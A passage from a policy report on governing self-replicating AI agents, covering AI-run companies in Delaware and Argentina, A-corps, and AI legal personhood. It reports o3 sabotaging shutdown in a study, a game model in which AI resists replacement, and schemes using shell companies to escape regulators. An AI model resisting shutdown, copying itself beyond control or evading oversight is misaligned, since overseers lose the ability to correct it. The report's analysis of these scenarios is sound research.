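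A single threshold also gives developers a reason to stop just short of it. If only agents above the threshold face a long approval process, and the rest carry no duties, a company may split an agent into two products or remove one permission on paper. Graded duties reduce the incentive to do this, because a company that avoids the heaviest duties still has some.

Engineers have long used graded scales for other machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale for remotely controlling undersea equipment and cites the levels of driving automation that regulators use for cars. It recommends stricter controls for AI agents at higher levels of autonomy. For replication, the steps could follow the three conditions instead of levels of autonomy.

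No special duties would apply to an agent that can't copy itself or lacks the means to do so. If an agent has both the ability and the means, and a person is accountable for it, the same duties would apply as under a licence, including a cap on copies and regular proof of control, plus a spending limit. An agent with the ability and the means but no accountable person would be in the highest class, if the law allowed its release at all.

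The middle step should also include a test of the whole agent. Only four of the 30 agents in the index came with a safety document about the agent rather than the model inside it, and 25 disclosed no internal safety results. A developer could meet most of this requirement by publishing tests it may already have run.

Clymer and colleagues also tie duties to abilities, for AI that does AI research. By the time agents do most of a developer's research and engineering, the developer should be able to detect agents that misuse its computers. By the time agents could quickly reach catastrophic abilities with little computing or human help, the developer should have secured its software against theft, including by the agents themselves. They say most such precautions take over two years to prepare, so the duties have to begin well before anyone crosses the threshold.

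They call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", which fits how they define them. A developer crosses the first when working without AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers would. This conveys how large the change is, but no inspector could measure it. The three conditions for replication are easier to check, since an inspector can test the system's ability to replicate, list its permissions and watch the owner shut down the copies.

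Graded duties also have drawbacks. Officials would have more boundaries to argue about, and small developers would have more forms to fill in. Human approval also tends to become less careful with repetition, and Feng and colleagues warn that a user who approves one request after another may stop reading them. If BobClaw sends Alice two hundred requests to rent a server, she may well approve most of them without looking. A spending limit and a cap on copies would still work in that case, so duties for agents like hers should rely more on those limits than on her approval.

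## Companies run by AI agents

If an ownerless agent cheats a customer, the customer has nobody obvious to sue, because the law doesn't treat software as a party to a contract or a lawsuit. A company could solve this problem without changing the legal status of software. As *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, the House of Lords held in *Salomon v Salomon* (1896) that a registered company is a legal person separate from its members, and American law takes the same approach. A company can own money, sign contracts and sue in its own name. If BobClaw ran one, the company would be the host's customer, and anyone BobClaw cheated could sue the company.

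Companies usually come with limited liability as well. The owners can lose what they put into the company, but its creditors can't normally take their houses. Someone who wants to release an agent has good reason to seek that protection, which the people the agent might harm could reasonably oppose.

### Shawn Bayern's company without members

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued about a decade ago that software could already run a company with no human in it. His argument relies on the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American form whose owners, called members, set most of its rules in an operating agreement. It works in three steps:

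1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to whatever a particular program decides.
3. The person withdraws, and the company carries on with no members.

According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, Bayern argues that existing statutes already let an operating agreement give legal effect to the states of an algorithm, much as a loan contract can tie its interest rate to a published figure. The law never has to recognise the program as a person for this to work.

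The last step is the most doubtful. Under a uniform act that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves once it has had no members for 90 days. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can change, but a judge might not agree. According to *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), a 2023 essay in *Science*, which John Nay also co-wrote, claimed only that several states have no law that "clearly prevents" AI from running a company without a person in charge. A court can still reject an arrangement that no statute clearly forbids.

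The online essay *Legal personhood corporate ownership and formation* objects that, in most if not all states, a natural person has to file the papers that create a company, and a board of legal persons has to run it. These requirements are a serious obstacle for an ordinary corporation, and Delaware goes further by requiring directors to be human. They matter less for Bayern's scheme, because a person files the papers before leaving, and an LLC usually doesn't need a board.

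Other critics object to what such companies would do. According to *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), the law professor Lynn LoPucki argued in 2018 for banning businesses run by algorithms because they would mostly be useful for crime. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes an AI-run parent company that creates a throwaway company to carry out an illegal task. The throwaway then ceases to exist, and the parent avoids responsibility.

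*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) points out that limited liability already encourages owners to take risks at other people's expense. Courts sometimes respond by "piercing the corporate veil", which means making the owners pay if they used the company for fraud or injustice. If a company has no members, a court that pierced the veil would find no owners to make pay. This is a good reason for states to close Bayern's route, but it doesn't show that they have.

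### Delaware's draft Artificial Intelligence Company Act

Delaware is considering a more closely supervised arrangement. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create a type of company managed by an AI agent, called an artificial intelligence company (AIC). AICs could exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a temporary trial in which officials relax some rules for selected firms.

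| Matter | Rule in the June draft |
|---|---|
| Who may form an AIC | A Delaware company, limited partnership or statutory trust that a state committee has admitted; it becomes the AIC's only member |
| What the agent may do | Run any lawful business except banking, within a stated purpose |
| Capital | Assets must exceed liabilities by more than a minimum that the Secretary of State sets, and the AIC must hold at least that minimum in cash or similar |
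| Insurance | Optional |
| Human roles | A named representative for the member, and a registered agent with a staffed office in Delaware |
| Suspension | The Secretary of State can suspend the trial at once and order the AIC to dissolve |
| Copies and subsidiaries | No rule on copies; an AIC can't be the member of another AIC |

Alice could not form an AIC in her own name. The draft lists individuals among the possible members of an AIC, but only entities can join the sandbox, so she would first need an ordinary Delaware company. No provision expressly requires a human to own that company. Her company would have to name an individual for officials to contact, but that individual would not be personally responsible for the agent's actions.

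The agent's powers would be broad, but narrower than some of the publicity suggests. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC can sue "at the agent's direction", but under the draft only the member may sue to enforce the company's rights. AICs could also test their services only with "counterparties", which covers entities but not individuals. Taken literally, this would stop them from selling to consumers. The drafters may not have meant that, since they also tell AICs to give customers the Attorney General's details for consumer complaints.

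One provision deals with the problem of intent, which has made the AI break-ins of 2026 hard to prosecute. The draft presumes that an agent intended everything it did and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen. It also presumes that the company knew whatever the agent could derive from its training. These presumptions would make it much easier to show fault in a dispute under the Delaware act, but a state can't change what federal prosecutors must prove under the CFAA.

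The draft also rules out Bayern's arrangement, because an AIC dissolves when it has no member. Applicants must swear that they are technically able to terminate the agent, and the AIC must keep a signed record of each action the agent takes. An AIC can be suspended immediately if the Secretary of State has reasonable grounds to think it is breaking the law or harming residents. The member may appeal to the sandbox committee but not to a court.

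These safeguards are weaker for an agent that copies itself. Dissolving a company doesn't switch off its software, and the sworn statement refers to "the AI agent", which might mean only the original. Each new service needs its own application, but a second copy offering the same service might not count as new. The ban on one AIC owning another prevents a chain of AICs, but an AIC could still set up ordinary LLCs if that fell within its stated purpose. The committee could limit the number of copies as a condition of entry, which would be sensible.

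The people making the public case for the plan have an interest in it. As Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee, set the minimum capital and decide on suspensions. Nay founded Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework for companies to take part. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* calls this arrangement "the catch".

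The state would also earn fees. The local news site Spotlight Delaware reports that taxes and fees on more than 2 million companies bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of Delaware's revenue. At the proposed annual tax of $1,000, even 10,000 AICs would add only $10 million, so the state may benefit more from remaining the usual legal home for American companies. These interests don't make the plan a bad one, but they are a reason to want outsiders to assess the trial.

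Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban would fail and that a legal identity gives victims "a defined target" for claims. This argument holds for firms that apply to the sandbox, but the sandbox is voluntary, and someone who wants to release an agent anonymously has no reason to ask a committee for permission. Most firms that apply already have an identifiable owner, and the draft would give that owner a liability shield. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer and the draft's principal author, told Spotlight Delaware that this shield was the incentive to take part.

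Delaware has not enacted the plan. State Representative Cyndie Romer told Spotlight Delaware that the General Assembly would not consider it until 2027, and it would then need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house. On 26 October 2026 James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee in Congress, wrote to Delaware's governor to request documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The AIC was still a proposal on 19 November, when Quinn (2026) explained it in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. If it passes, the sandbox will last 30 months, and each company will have up to 24 months to complete its test.

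### Argentina's non-human companies

President Javier Milei's proposal for Argentina has far fewer safeguards. It would create a category of "non-human corporations" run by AI agents or robots. He announced it on 3 June 2026 in a *Financial Times* article titled "Argentina Invites AI to Free Itself". RealClearWorld's *Milei's AI Gamble* (2026) reports that he compared the idea to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602 and wanted Buenos Aires to be for AI what Amsterdam was for sailing ships.

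Human shareholders in Argentina's AI corporations "may participate, but are not required", according to *Is Argentina's AI Corporation Law Terrifying or an Opportunity for Extreme Good?* (Stevens, 2026). An AIC must have a member who puts in money and can shut down its agent, but an Argentine AI corporation might have nobody in either role. The same package would leave AI unregulated and set a low corporate tax rate, which could attract companies that other countries had turned away.

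The Irish Times' *Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning that a country might become "an AI state" where non-human corporations in effect rule the people. The companies would have to become very rich for this to happen, but the agents that have published their accounts so far have lost money. The more immediate concern is that an Argentine company could trade with customers in other countries, whose courts might struggle to reach its assets.

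Stevens wrote in June that the government had submitted the legislation to Congress. It had not become law by early December, when *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) still described it as Milei's proposal.

### The A-corp and the problem of counting copies

Both plans depend on people being able to tell which agent runs the company. *How to Count AIs*, which two law professors and a philosopher published in March 2026, argues that this is often difficult. It opens with an imaginary case in which the Claude app offers to speed up a user's slow home internet connection, and the user accepts. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, which work with other companies' models, and some of those models consult a crowd-sourced mapping service. Three months later the FBI comes to the user's door because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network.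 The log contains the name of a version of Claude that no company admits to running, and some of the other agents no longer exist.

It isn't obvious whether the story contains one Claude or eighteen. The copies began with the same weights, but each had its own task and memory. They may have shared a goal with one another, or with some of the other companies' models. An agent can also change gradually, as its developer updates the weights and its memory grows, until little of the original remains. Inspecting the weights can't settle the question, because researchers can't yet reliably read a model's goals from them.

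Arbel and colleagues distinguish two tasks for the law. "Thin" identification connects each action to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identification divides AI systems into lasting units that each pursue a coherent set of goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that misbehaved. They think the law needs both, because even careful owners can't foresee or monitor every decision an agent makes. Similarly, if a shop assistant attacks a customer, courts may hold the employer liable but also punish the assistant.

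They illustrate thick identification with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about her sister, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is content so long as one of them succeeds, punishment works even less well, because Anna will willingly confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her money before a court can seize it. The law would have to treat the twins as two people in the first situation and as one in the second.

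Experiments can partly settle whether AI copies resemble the selfish twins or the loyal ones. Arbel and colleagues cite a Palisade Research study in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models' self-interest extends to their copies. They may be right, but small changes in a prompt can affect a model's behavior for many reasons, so this is weak evidence about the models' goals.

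The proposed algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, would avoid the need to count an AI agent's copies. It would be a legal person that AI agents run and identifiable humans own, with ownership on public record. An agent would need the A-corp's secure digital certificate to sign a contract or spend money on its behalf, and the law would not treat anything done without the certificate as an act of the A-corp. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could grant limited permissions to other agents, including its own copies.

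The certificate provides thin identification, since every certified act can be traced to an owner. For thick identification, Arbel and colleagues rely on incentives. An agent needs computing power and money for almost anything it does, and the A-corp would hold both. A manager that gave broad permissions to an agent with different goals could lose everything to it, so managers would check carefully before sharing control. A-corps whose managers chose badly would waste their money and go out of business. Over time, each surviving A-corp should behave like a single agent with consistent goals, and the risk of losing its assets should deter it from harming people.

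The first half of this argument is persuasive. Human firms limit who can sign cheques for much the same reason, and the law can fine a firm without knowing which employee made a mistake. The second half depends on A-corps having enough to lose. Competition rewards companies that keep their money, which they can do by escaping liability for harm as well as by preventing it. Badly run A-corps may also do a lot of damage before competition puts them out of business.

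The scheme would also have to be compulsory to reach the agents that cause most concern, and Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough. LoPucki fears that AI-run companies would move to the most permissive jurisdiction. In response, Arbel and colleagues suggest making access to American markets and computing depend on compliance. This would put real pressure on agents that rent servers, but it would have little effect on agents that steal access to them.

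### Hoel and Aguirre's machine corporations

Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In a December 2026 paper, which Markovic summarises, they call companies run by AI "machine corporations", or M-corps, and argue that these would have a company's rights but little of its accountability.

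In their main scenario, somebody registers thousands of M-corps in the Marshall Islands, which already lets software partly govern a company. The M-corps do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group files several court challenges at once, moves any assets the regulator could reach to sister companies, and creates new companies to hold them. This resembles what security specialists call a Sybil attack, in which one actor pretends to be many, except that each false identity would be a real company with the right to sue.

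Criminals already use networks of shell companies, but an AI agent could set one up faster and at lower cost. It could handle the filings for a thousand companies itself, without relying on lawyers and nominees who may make mistakes or talk to the police. Registration fees and identity checks would still slow it down, particularly where a clerk has to approve each application.

Hoel and Aguirre also argue that fines alone are a weak deterrent. If a company can't pay more than it owns, then

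expected penalty = chance of a penalty × the smaller of the fine and the company's assets

Suppose that breaking a rule would earn a company $1 million and carries a 20% chance of a $10 million fine. If the company can pay the full fine, the expected penalty is $2 million, which is more than it would gain. If it keeps only $500,000 in assets that a court could seize, the expected penalty falls to $100,000, and breaking the rule becomes profitable. A human manager of the poorer company would have the same financial incentive but would also risk prison. Nobody can imprison an M-corp, and dissolving it achieves little if a sister company takes over its business.

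This is a problem for the A-corp too, because its good behaviour depends on the risk of losing assets. Most American states already have a rule against moving assets to avoid creditors, but enforcing it against thousands of companies would be slow. Proving an M-corp's intent could also be hard. Its reasoning might be spread across millions or billions of documents, and some developers are training models to reason in forms that are harder for people to read. Presumptions like those in the Delaware draft would reduce this difficulty, at least in the cases they covered.

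Hoel and Aguirre would let a company register or do business in a country or state only if a known person really controlled it and was responsible for what it did. They would also ban AI reasoning that people can't read, make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability, and tie each agent to a human supervisor through a national registry. They point out that state bans on AI personhood would not stop M-corps, because an M-corp is legally an ordinary company.

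Requiring a responsible human would be a small burden for most businesses, because they already have one. The requirement is harder to enforce against people determined to evade it. Hoel and Aguirre admit they have not worked out how to stop someone from accepting money to be the responsible human in name only, or how far one country can restrict companies formed in another. A legislature could also easily satisfy the wording but miss the purpose with a role like Delaware's named representative, since a person who only receives letters doesn't control anything.

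### A thousand copies and a $10 million loss

Suppose an agent running a company makes 1,000 copies of itself, and each copy causes $10,000 of damage, for a total loss of $10 million. The company has $500,000 and no other debts. In the Delaware case, suppose also that the Secretary of State has set the minimum capital at $100,000.

| Scheme | Whom the victims can sue | What they can collect | Who should be able to stop the copies |
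|---|---|---|---|
| Bayern's LLC with no members | The company | At most $500,000, or 5% of the loss | Nobody inside the company |
| Delaware's AIC | The AIC, and perhaps its member | $500,000, and possibly much more from the member | The member |
| Argentina's non-human company | The company | Probably at most $500,000 | Nobody, if it has no shareholders |
| A-corp | The A-corp, and its owner if the owner was careless | $500,000, plus the owner's money in some cases | The AI manager and its owner |
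| Hoel and Aguirre's rule | The company and its responsible human | $500,000, plus whatever the human can pay | The responsible human |

The Delaware result is uncertain because two parts of the draft conflict. The member must keep adding money so that the AIC's assets exceed its liabilities by more than the minimum, and a creditor may enforce that duty. If the AIC had liabilities of $10 million, the member would owe it more than $9.6 million. But the draft protects the member from liability for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". If courts enforced the duty despite this protection, the member would lose most of the limited liability that Zeberkiewicz describes. Otherwise, most of the victims' losses would go unpaid.

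The timing of the harm could also matter, because one of the draft's protections for the member applies only if the AIC had enough capital when the harmful act took place. If the copies caused their damage one after another, the AIC would fall below the required level once 40 of them had caused $400,000 in damage. Victims of the other 960 could then argue that the AIC was merely the member's instrument. In California, AB 316 would also prevent a member that had used the agent from using the agent's autonomy as a defense. But the member might itself be a small company with little to seize, although applicants have to prove that they have adequate capital.

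Delaware's capital rule would limit sister companies more effectively than it would limit copies. Someone who put 1,000 copies into separate AICs would need at least $100 million in capital, plus $1 million a year for tax. Keeping them all in one AIC would require only the original $100,000 in capital. A legislature could fix this by raising the minimum with the number of copies. At $10,000 a copy, the reserve would cover this particular loss in full.

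Victims would have to show that a copy belonging to the A-corp harmed them, but they would not need to know which one. The certificate makes this easy when a copy has signed a contract. But a copy that crashes a stranger's website doesn't need to present a certificate, so the victim might have to find out who rented its server. Even if victims could always identify the A-corp, it could lose only $500,000 for causing $10 million of damage. Its human owner would have to pay more only if reasonable care could have prevented the harm, and failing to limit the number of copies would be good evidence of carelessness.

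If the agent followed Hoel and Aguirre's scenario and divided its $500,000 equally among 1,000 sister companies, each would have $500. A victim who had lost $10,000 would spend far more than $500 suing one of them. The obvious remedy is to treat companies as one if the same agent, or agents with the same goals, run them all. Arbel and colleagues' example of the loyal twins supports that remedy, even though they are far more optimistic about AI-run companies than Hoel and Aguirre.

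Naming a responsible human would add little to the compensation, because few people have $10 million. That person would not automatically face criminal penalties either, since prosecutors usually have to prove knowledge or intent. The human would be most useful earlier, when they could stop the copying. If they had capped the agent at 50 copies and the damage per copy had stayed the same, the loss would have been $500,000, which the company could have paid in full.

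## Legal personhood and rights for AI systems

When an AI agent runs a company, the company holds the rights, and the agent is only software. A more radical proposal is to make the AI system itself a legal person, able to own property, make contracts and sue in its own name. If a self-replicating agent had this status, deleting one of its copies, now routine maintenance, could become a legal wrong.

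### Convenience and moral worth

In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, distinguishes two reasons for making something a legal person. The instrumental reason is convenience. The law treats a company as a person because trade is easier when customers can contract with it and sue it, which doesn't require anyone to believe that the company has feelings. The inherent reason is moral worth. The law came to recognise enslaved people and married women as full persons because denying them that status was unjust.

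The two reasons for granting AI systems personhood lead to different rights. Personhood meant to give victims someone to sue requires the system to have money and an address, and the state can end it once the arrangement stops being useful. A driverless taxi with no inner life could qualify. If the aim is instead to protect the system's own interests, a system that could suffer might deserve protection even if it owns nothing and protecting it burdens everyone else.

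Courts have been reluctant to extend the second kind beyond humans. When campaigners sought the release of two captive chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, American judges accepted that the animals were intelligent but held that rights go with duties, which a chimpanzee can't bear. Critics replied that infants can't bear duties either. An AI agent is in roughly the opposite position because it could probably keep a contract, but nobody has shown that it has any experiences to protect.

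### Europe's "electronic persons"

The best-known official proposal for AI legal personhood was based on convenience. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating a specific legal status for robots in the long run. The most advanced could become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. Parliament listed this as one of several options, alongside compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

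In April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics objected to legal personhood for robots in an open letter to the European Commission. They argued that Parliament had overestimated what robots could do and that no existing model of personhood fitted them. In their view, treating a robot like a natural person would give it human rights, such as a right to dignity or to pay. Treating it like a company or a trust would still require people to direct it, as they direct companies and trusts.

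The Commission never proposed the new status. An expert group it had appointed concluded in 2019 that liability law did not need such a status, since existing people and organisations could bear responsibility for almost all the harm AI systems cause. Parliament reversed its position in October 2020 with a resolution stating that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The EU's later laws on AI and defective products put their duties on companies and people instead.

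### A person that owns nothing

Chesterman uses the European idea to show how personhood could help manufacturers avoid liability. Suppose an autonomous car injures a pedestrian. If the car is a legal person, its manufacturer can argue that the car should pay. The pedestrian could then win a judgment against a car that may have no money. Limited liability already carries a similar risk, but a company usually has some money from its shareholders.

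He concludes that most legal systems could grant AI systems legal personhood, but that none has to and none should for now. The law can already treat an algorithm's mistake as its user's, much as a slip of the pen binds the writer. In the near term, he would require developers to make their systems traceable, supervise them closely and set aside money to cover possible harm.

A legislature could meet part of this objection by requiring each electronic person to hold a minimum amount of money, as Delaware's draft does for companies run by AI agents. It could also keep the manufacturer liable alongside the machine. Under both rules, the manufacturer would have little chance of using the machine's personhood to avoid liability, but victims would also gain little from that personhood, since the manufacturer could carry the same insurance. The instrumental case for personhood is therefore weak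 wherever a solvent human or company can be held liable for the system. It is stronger for an agent whose owner has died, although personhood would not give that agent any money to compensate victims.

### American bans and the Pope's warning

At least three American states have ruled out AI personhood by statute: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Idaho's law denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota excludes AI from its legal definition of a person, and Utah forbids government bodies to grant or recognise its personhood. Ohio legislators introduced a bill in 2025 that would also bar AI systems from owning property, managing a company or marrying.

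These laws prevent courts from recognising AI rights that the legislature never considered. They don't forbid anyone to run, copy or release an agent, or to put one in charge of a company. A later legislature could also repeal them.

Pope Leo XIV made Chesterman's point in moral terms. He told a group of AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, Catholic World News reported.

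### The game in which both sides attack

The most developed argument for AI rights, made in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), is that some rights would make people safer, whether or not AI systems have feelings. The argument concerns future systems of roughly human ability, with goals that differ somewhat from their owners' and enough power to resist being shut down.

Present law treats such a system as property. A company whose AI shares only 40% of the company's goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the police and courts will back the company. A system that can plan ahead will foresee this and have a reason to act before it is replaced. Threats of punishment will do little to deter it, because it already expects to be deleted.

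Salib and Goldstein model the conflict between humans and AI systems as a game with invented payoffs. An "attack" is anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so retraining an AI system or switching it off counts as an attack by humans.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave the AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

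If the other side attacks, attacking back yields 1,000 instead of nothing. If the other side is peaceful, attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000. Whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking, so both attack and end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A simple right not to be deleted, which works as a transfer from humans to the AI, would not reliably solve the problem. In one version, humans keep the AI working for them but treat it less harshly, with payoffs of 3,500 for humans and 1,500 for the AI. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting. But if attacking a peaceful opponent yields only 3,999, giving the AI the more than 1,000 it needs would leave humans with less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. The AI would also know that humans would be tempted to withdraw a right that costs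 them money.

Humans and AIs could not rely on a treaty not to attack each other, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which companies already have. An AI could, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time, and then make another bargain. Property rights would stop the AI's owner from confiscating the proceeds, and the right to sue would stop people from threatening to destroy the AI to get better terms.

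In the model, each side gains 3 from each trade. After 1,667 trades, each has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking a peaceful opponent. If trade can continue indefinitely, peace becomes the better choice for both.

### How much the model proves

Trade makes peace possible in this model but does not guarantee it. If one side expects an attack, it should still attack first. Suppose peaceful trade is worth V in total, and one side thinks there is a probability q that the other will attack before trade begins. Trading is better only if

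V × (1 − q) > 1,000 × q + 5,000 × (1 − q)

This holds as long as q is below about 83% when V is 10,000, or below 50% when V is 6,000. If V is only 5,001, even a 0.1% chance of attack makes attacking first the better choice. Salib and Goldstein recognise that mutual attack is still a stable outcome. They would grant rights early, before AI systems are dangerous, as a costly signal that humans intend to cooperate.

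The result also depends on how much less the parties value later gains than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein leave out this discounting and say that including it would generally mean only that more trades were needed. That is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth 0.06% less than the one before, the total never exceeds 3 ÷ 0.0006, or 5,000, however long trade lasts. At one trade a day, this is a discount of about 20% a year. With thousands of trades a day, the discount per trade would easily be small enough, provided that each trade was still worth 3.

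Whether humans would have anything to sell is a harder problem. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that hiring someone who is worse than you at a job can still be worthwhile. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour might do her own tax return in half an hour, but she saves money by paying an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers and use all its chips for more valuable work. This works because people don't need AI chips to live, but they do need energy, and an AI short of energy might prefer to take theirs.

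Critics can also object that property makes an AI more powerful. It could spend its earnings on weapons or on improving itself until it no longer needed to trade. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen and would attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight. Penalties would depend on how much power the AI gained from a violation, since the violation might harm nobody at the time. These duties are sensible, but enforcing them relies on officials noticing a violation before the AI becomes too strong to punish.

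They consider today's systems too weak for the game to apply, because humans can reliably switch them off. OpenAI failed for nearly two weeks to notice what its agents were doing, which casts some doubt on that judgement, although it could still have switched them off.

Salib and Goldstein's argument does not support free replication. They model all AI systems as a single player, which makes sense if the copies share goals and can coordinate. But if that player can multiply at will, it may soon have more to gain from attacking. They therefore say that AI systems should have no right to reproduce. Raising a child takes years of effort, while copying an agent takes hardly any, and unsupervised copies could outnumber people many times over.

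### A right to exist, with an off-switch

Several prominent figures, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, fear that giving AI systems rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous one. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that an AI system could have rights and still be legally switched off. The problem doesn't arise for AI-run companies, because the state can dissolve them. It would arise only if the law recognised an AI system as a natural person, the status humans have, which a state can't take away.

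Alexander and Simon suggest that such a person would have a right to continue existing. To qualify, an AI system would need to reason, govern itself, keep the same identity over time, keep its promises, and perhaps be conscious. They don't think any current system meets these criteria, and they don't recommend building one that would.

The argument depends on the difference between suspension and deletion. If engineers stop a system but store its weights and current state, they can later restart it where it left off. Suspension restricts the system's liberty, as quarantine restricts a person's, but does not end its existence. The system might even lose less than a quarantined person, because it would not age or feel time pass. A board of humans and AI persons would review each suspension, and a representative would speak for the suspended system. Without regular review, a suspension could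 last forever and amount to deletion.

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) likewise denies that personhood would include "a right to roam free". These arguments show that rights need not stop a court from ordering a shutdown. They help less with an agent that has already spread, because an order to suspend it is useful only if somebody can find its copies.

### Whether each copy has rights

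In human rights law, the number of people involved is rarely in question. Suppose BobClaw somehow met every test for personhood and then made 999 copies of itself. The law could count the resulting 1,000 agents in at least three ways.

If the person is the set of weights, BobClaw and all its copies are one person, along with the thousands of strangers' agents that may run on the same open-weight model. If each running copy is a person, there are a thousand persons, and BobClaw can create more at any time. If the person is a continuing memory and character, the copies begin as one person and become many as their experiences diverge, with no obvious moment at which a court could say they had separated.

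The second method would be disastrous for any right that people hold in equal shares. *Human Indignity* warns that software with civil rights could quickly make human votes irrelevant. A population of 100 agents that doubles every four days grows to about 18,000 in a month, enough to outvote a small town. A legislature could avoid this by giving the whole lineage one vote, or by giving AI systems none. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on political rights, but they note that American courts enforce non-citizens' contracts even though non-citizens can't vote in many elections.

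Alexander and Simon make a persistent identity a condition of personhood. They argue that the many short-lived instances of a language model do not form one accountable individual. A robot might qualify more easily if all its thinking and memory were in its own body and nobody could back it up. By this test, an agent that constantly copies itself is one of the weakest candidates for personhood. A legislature that adopted the test would also avoid rewarding agents for multiplying.

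### Whether deleting a copy wrongs it

If copies can be persons, deleting one may be harmful even if others survive. Alexander and Simon cite the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who rejects the idea that an artificial person's life is less important because the person is easy to duplicate. The loss may still depend on how long the copy has been separate from its original, since a copy that has worked alone for six months has memories that exist nowhere else, while one made a minute ago has almost none.

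Saving those memories could cost very little. If a copy runs on a public model, officials need to keep only what makes it distinctive, and the text files of a typical OpenClaw agent take up about 50 kilobytes. The files of 18,000 such copies would take up about 900 megabytes, less than many films, although copies with long memories would need more. Running those copies at $24 a day each would cost $432,000 a day. Even for a large population, a right to preservation would therefore be a small burden, and far less expensive to honor than a right to keep running.

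### Whether punishment reaches the other copies

Copying also weakens punishment. Suppose one copy cheats a customer of $3,000, passes the money to the other copies and is then deleted. If a replacement costs $100, the group is still $2,900 better off. Deletion would deter the copy only if it cared more about its own survival than about the goals it shared with the others, and the loyal twins that Arbel and colleagues describe do not.

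Separate legal identities make it harder for courts to stop an AI system that controls several companies. *Human Indignity* quotes the law professor Lynn LoPucki on an algorithm that controls companies in three jurisdictions. Each company is a separate person, so if one court closes the first and another seizes the second's assets, the third is unaffected. LoPucki notes that in some places, forming a new company takes an hour and costs $70.

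A court could punish every copy for what one did, but if the copies are separate persons, that is collective punishment. It would be better to treat recovering the money separately from suspending the other copies. Courts could recover the $3,000 from any copy that received it, as they can recover stolen money from a thief's relatives. They could also suspend the other copies without finding them guilty, because software with the same weights and instructions may do the same thing again. Alexander and Simon's comparison with quarantine fits such a suspension well, since people in quarantine have usually done nothing wrong.

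The law should also count copies consistently. If an agent's thousand copies each hold their own rights, a court should not treat them as a single agent when it assigns blame.

### Who would give a replicating agent a claim to continue

| Position | Claim to continue | Claim to make more copies |
|---|---|---|
| Present law, including the state bans | None | None |
| *Law at the Speed of AI* | None; each agent is a registered object tied to a responsible person | Only within that person's authority |
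| Chesterman | None now, but he would reconsider for a conscious and accountable system | None; one option he lists is to make creating self-replicating machines a crime |
| Salib and Goldstein | Indirect: it could buy computing and sue anyone who damaged it | None |
| Alexander and Simon | Preservation of its weights and state, if it qualifies as a person | None proposed |
| *Against Coercion* (2026) | Ownership of its weights and the computing it needs to exist | Left open |

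*Against Coercion* makes the strongest claim, proposing a social contract between humans and AI systems. An AI that qualified would own its weights and the computing resources it needs, and nobody could take them away, just as nobody may take a person's organs. The paper predicts that AI systems with this security would help humans suppress any system that tried to seize power, because they too would have something to lose.

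The proposed bargain may work with a fixed number of AI systems. If each copy acquires the same right, however, the obligations would become too large to meet, because an agent could increase what others owe it by copying itself. *Against Coercion* leaves open how to count copies and which systems qualify. Without answers to both questions, a legislature could not safely adopt the proposal for agents that can replicate.

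None of these positions would protect the worm in the television boxes. The boxes' owners could remove it whatever its legal status, because even a human being with a full right to life has no right to live in a stranger's house. If the worm were a person, the owners might at most have to let somebody save a copy first.

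## How a rule could be enforced against an agent that copies itself

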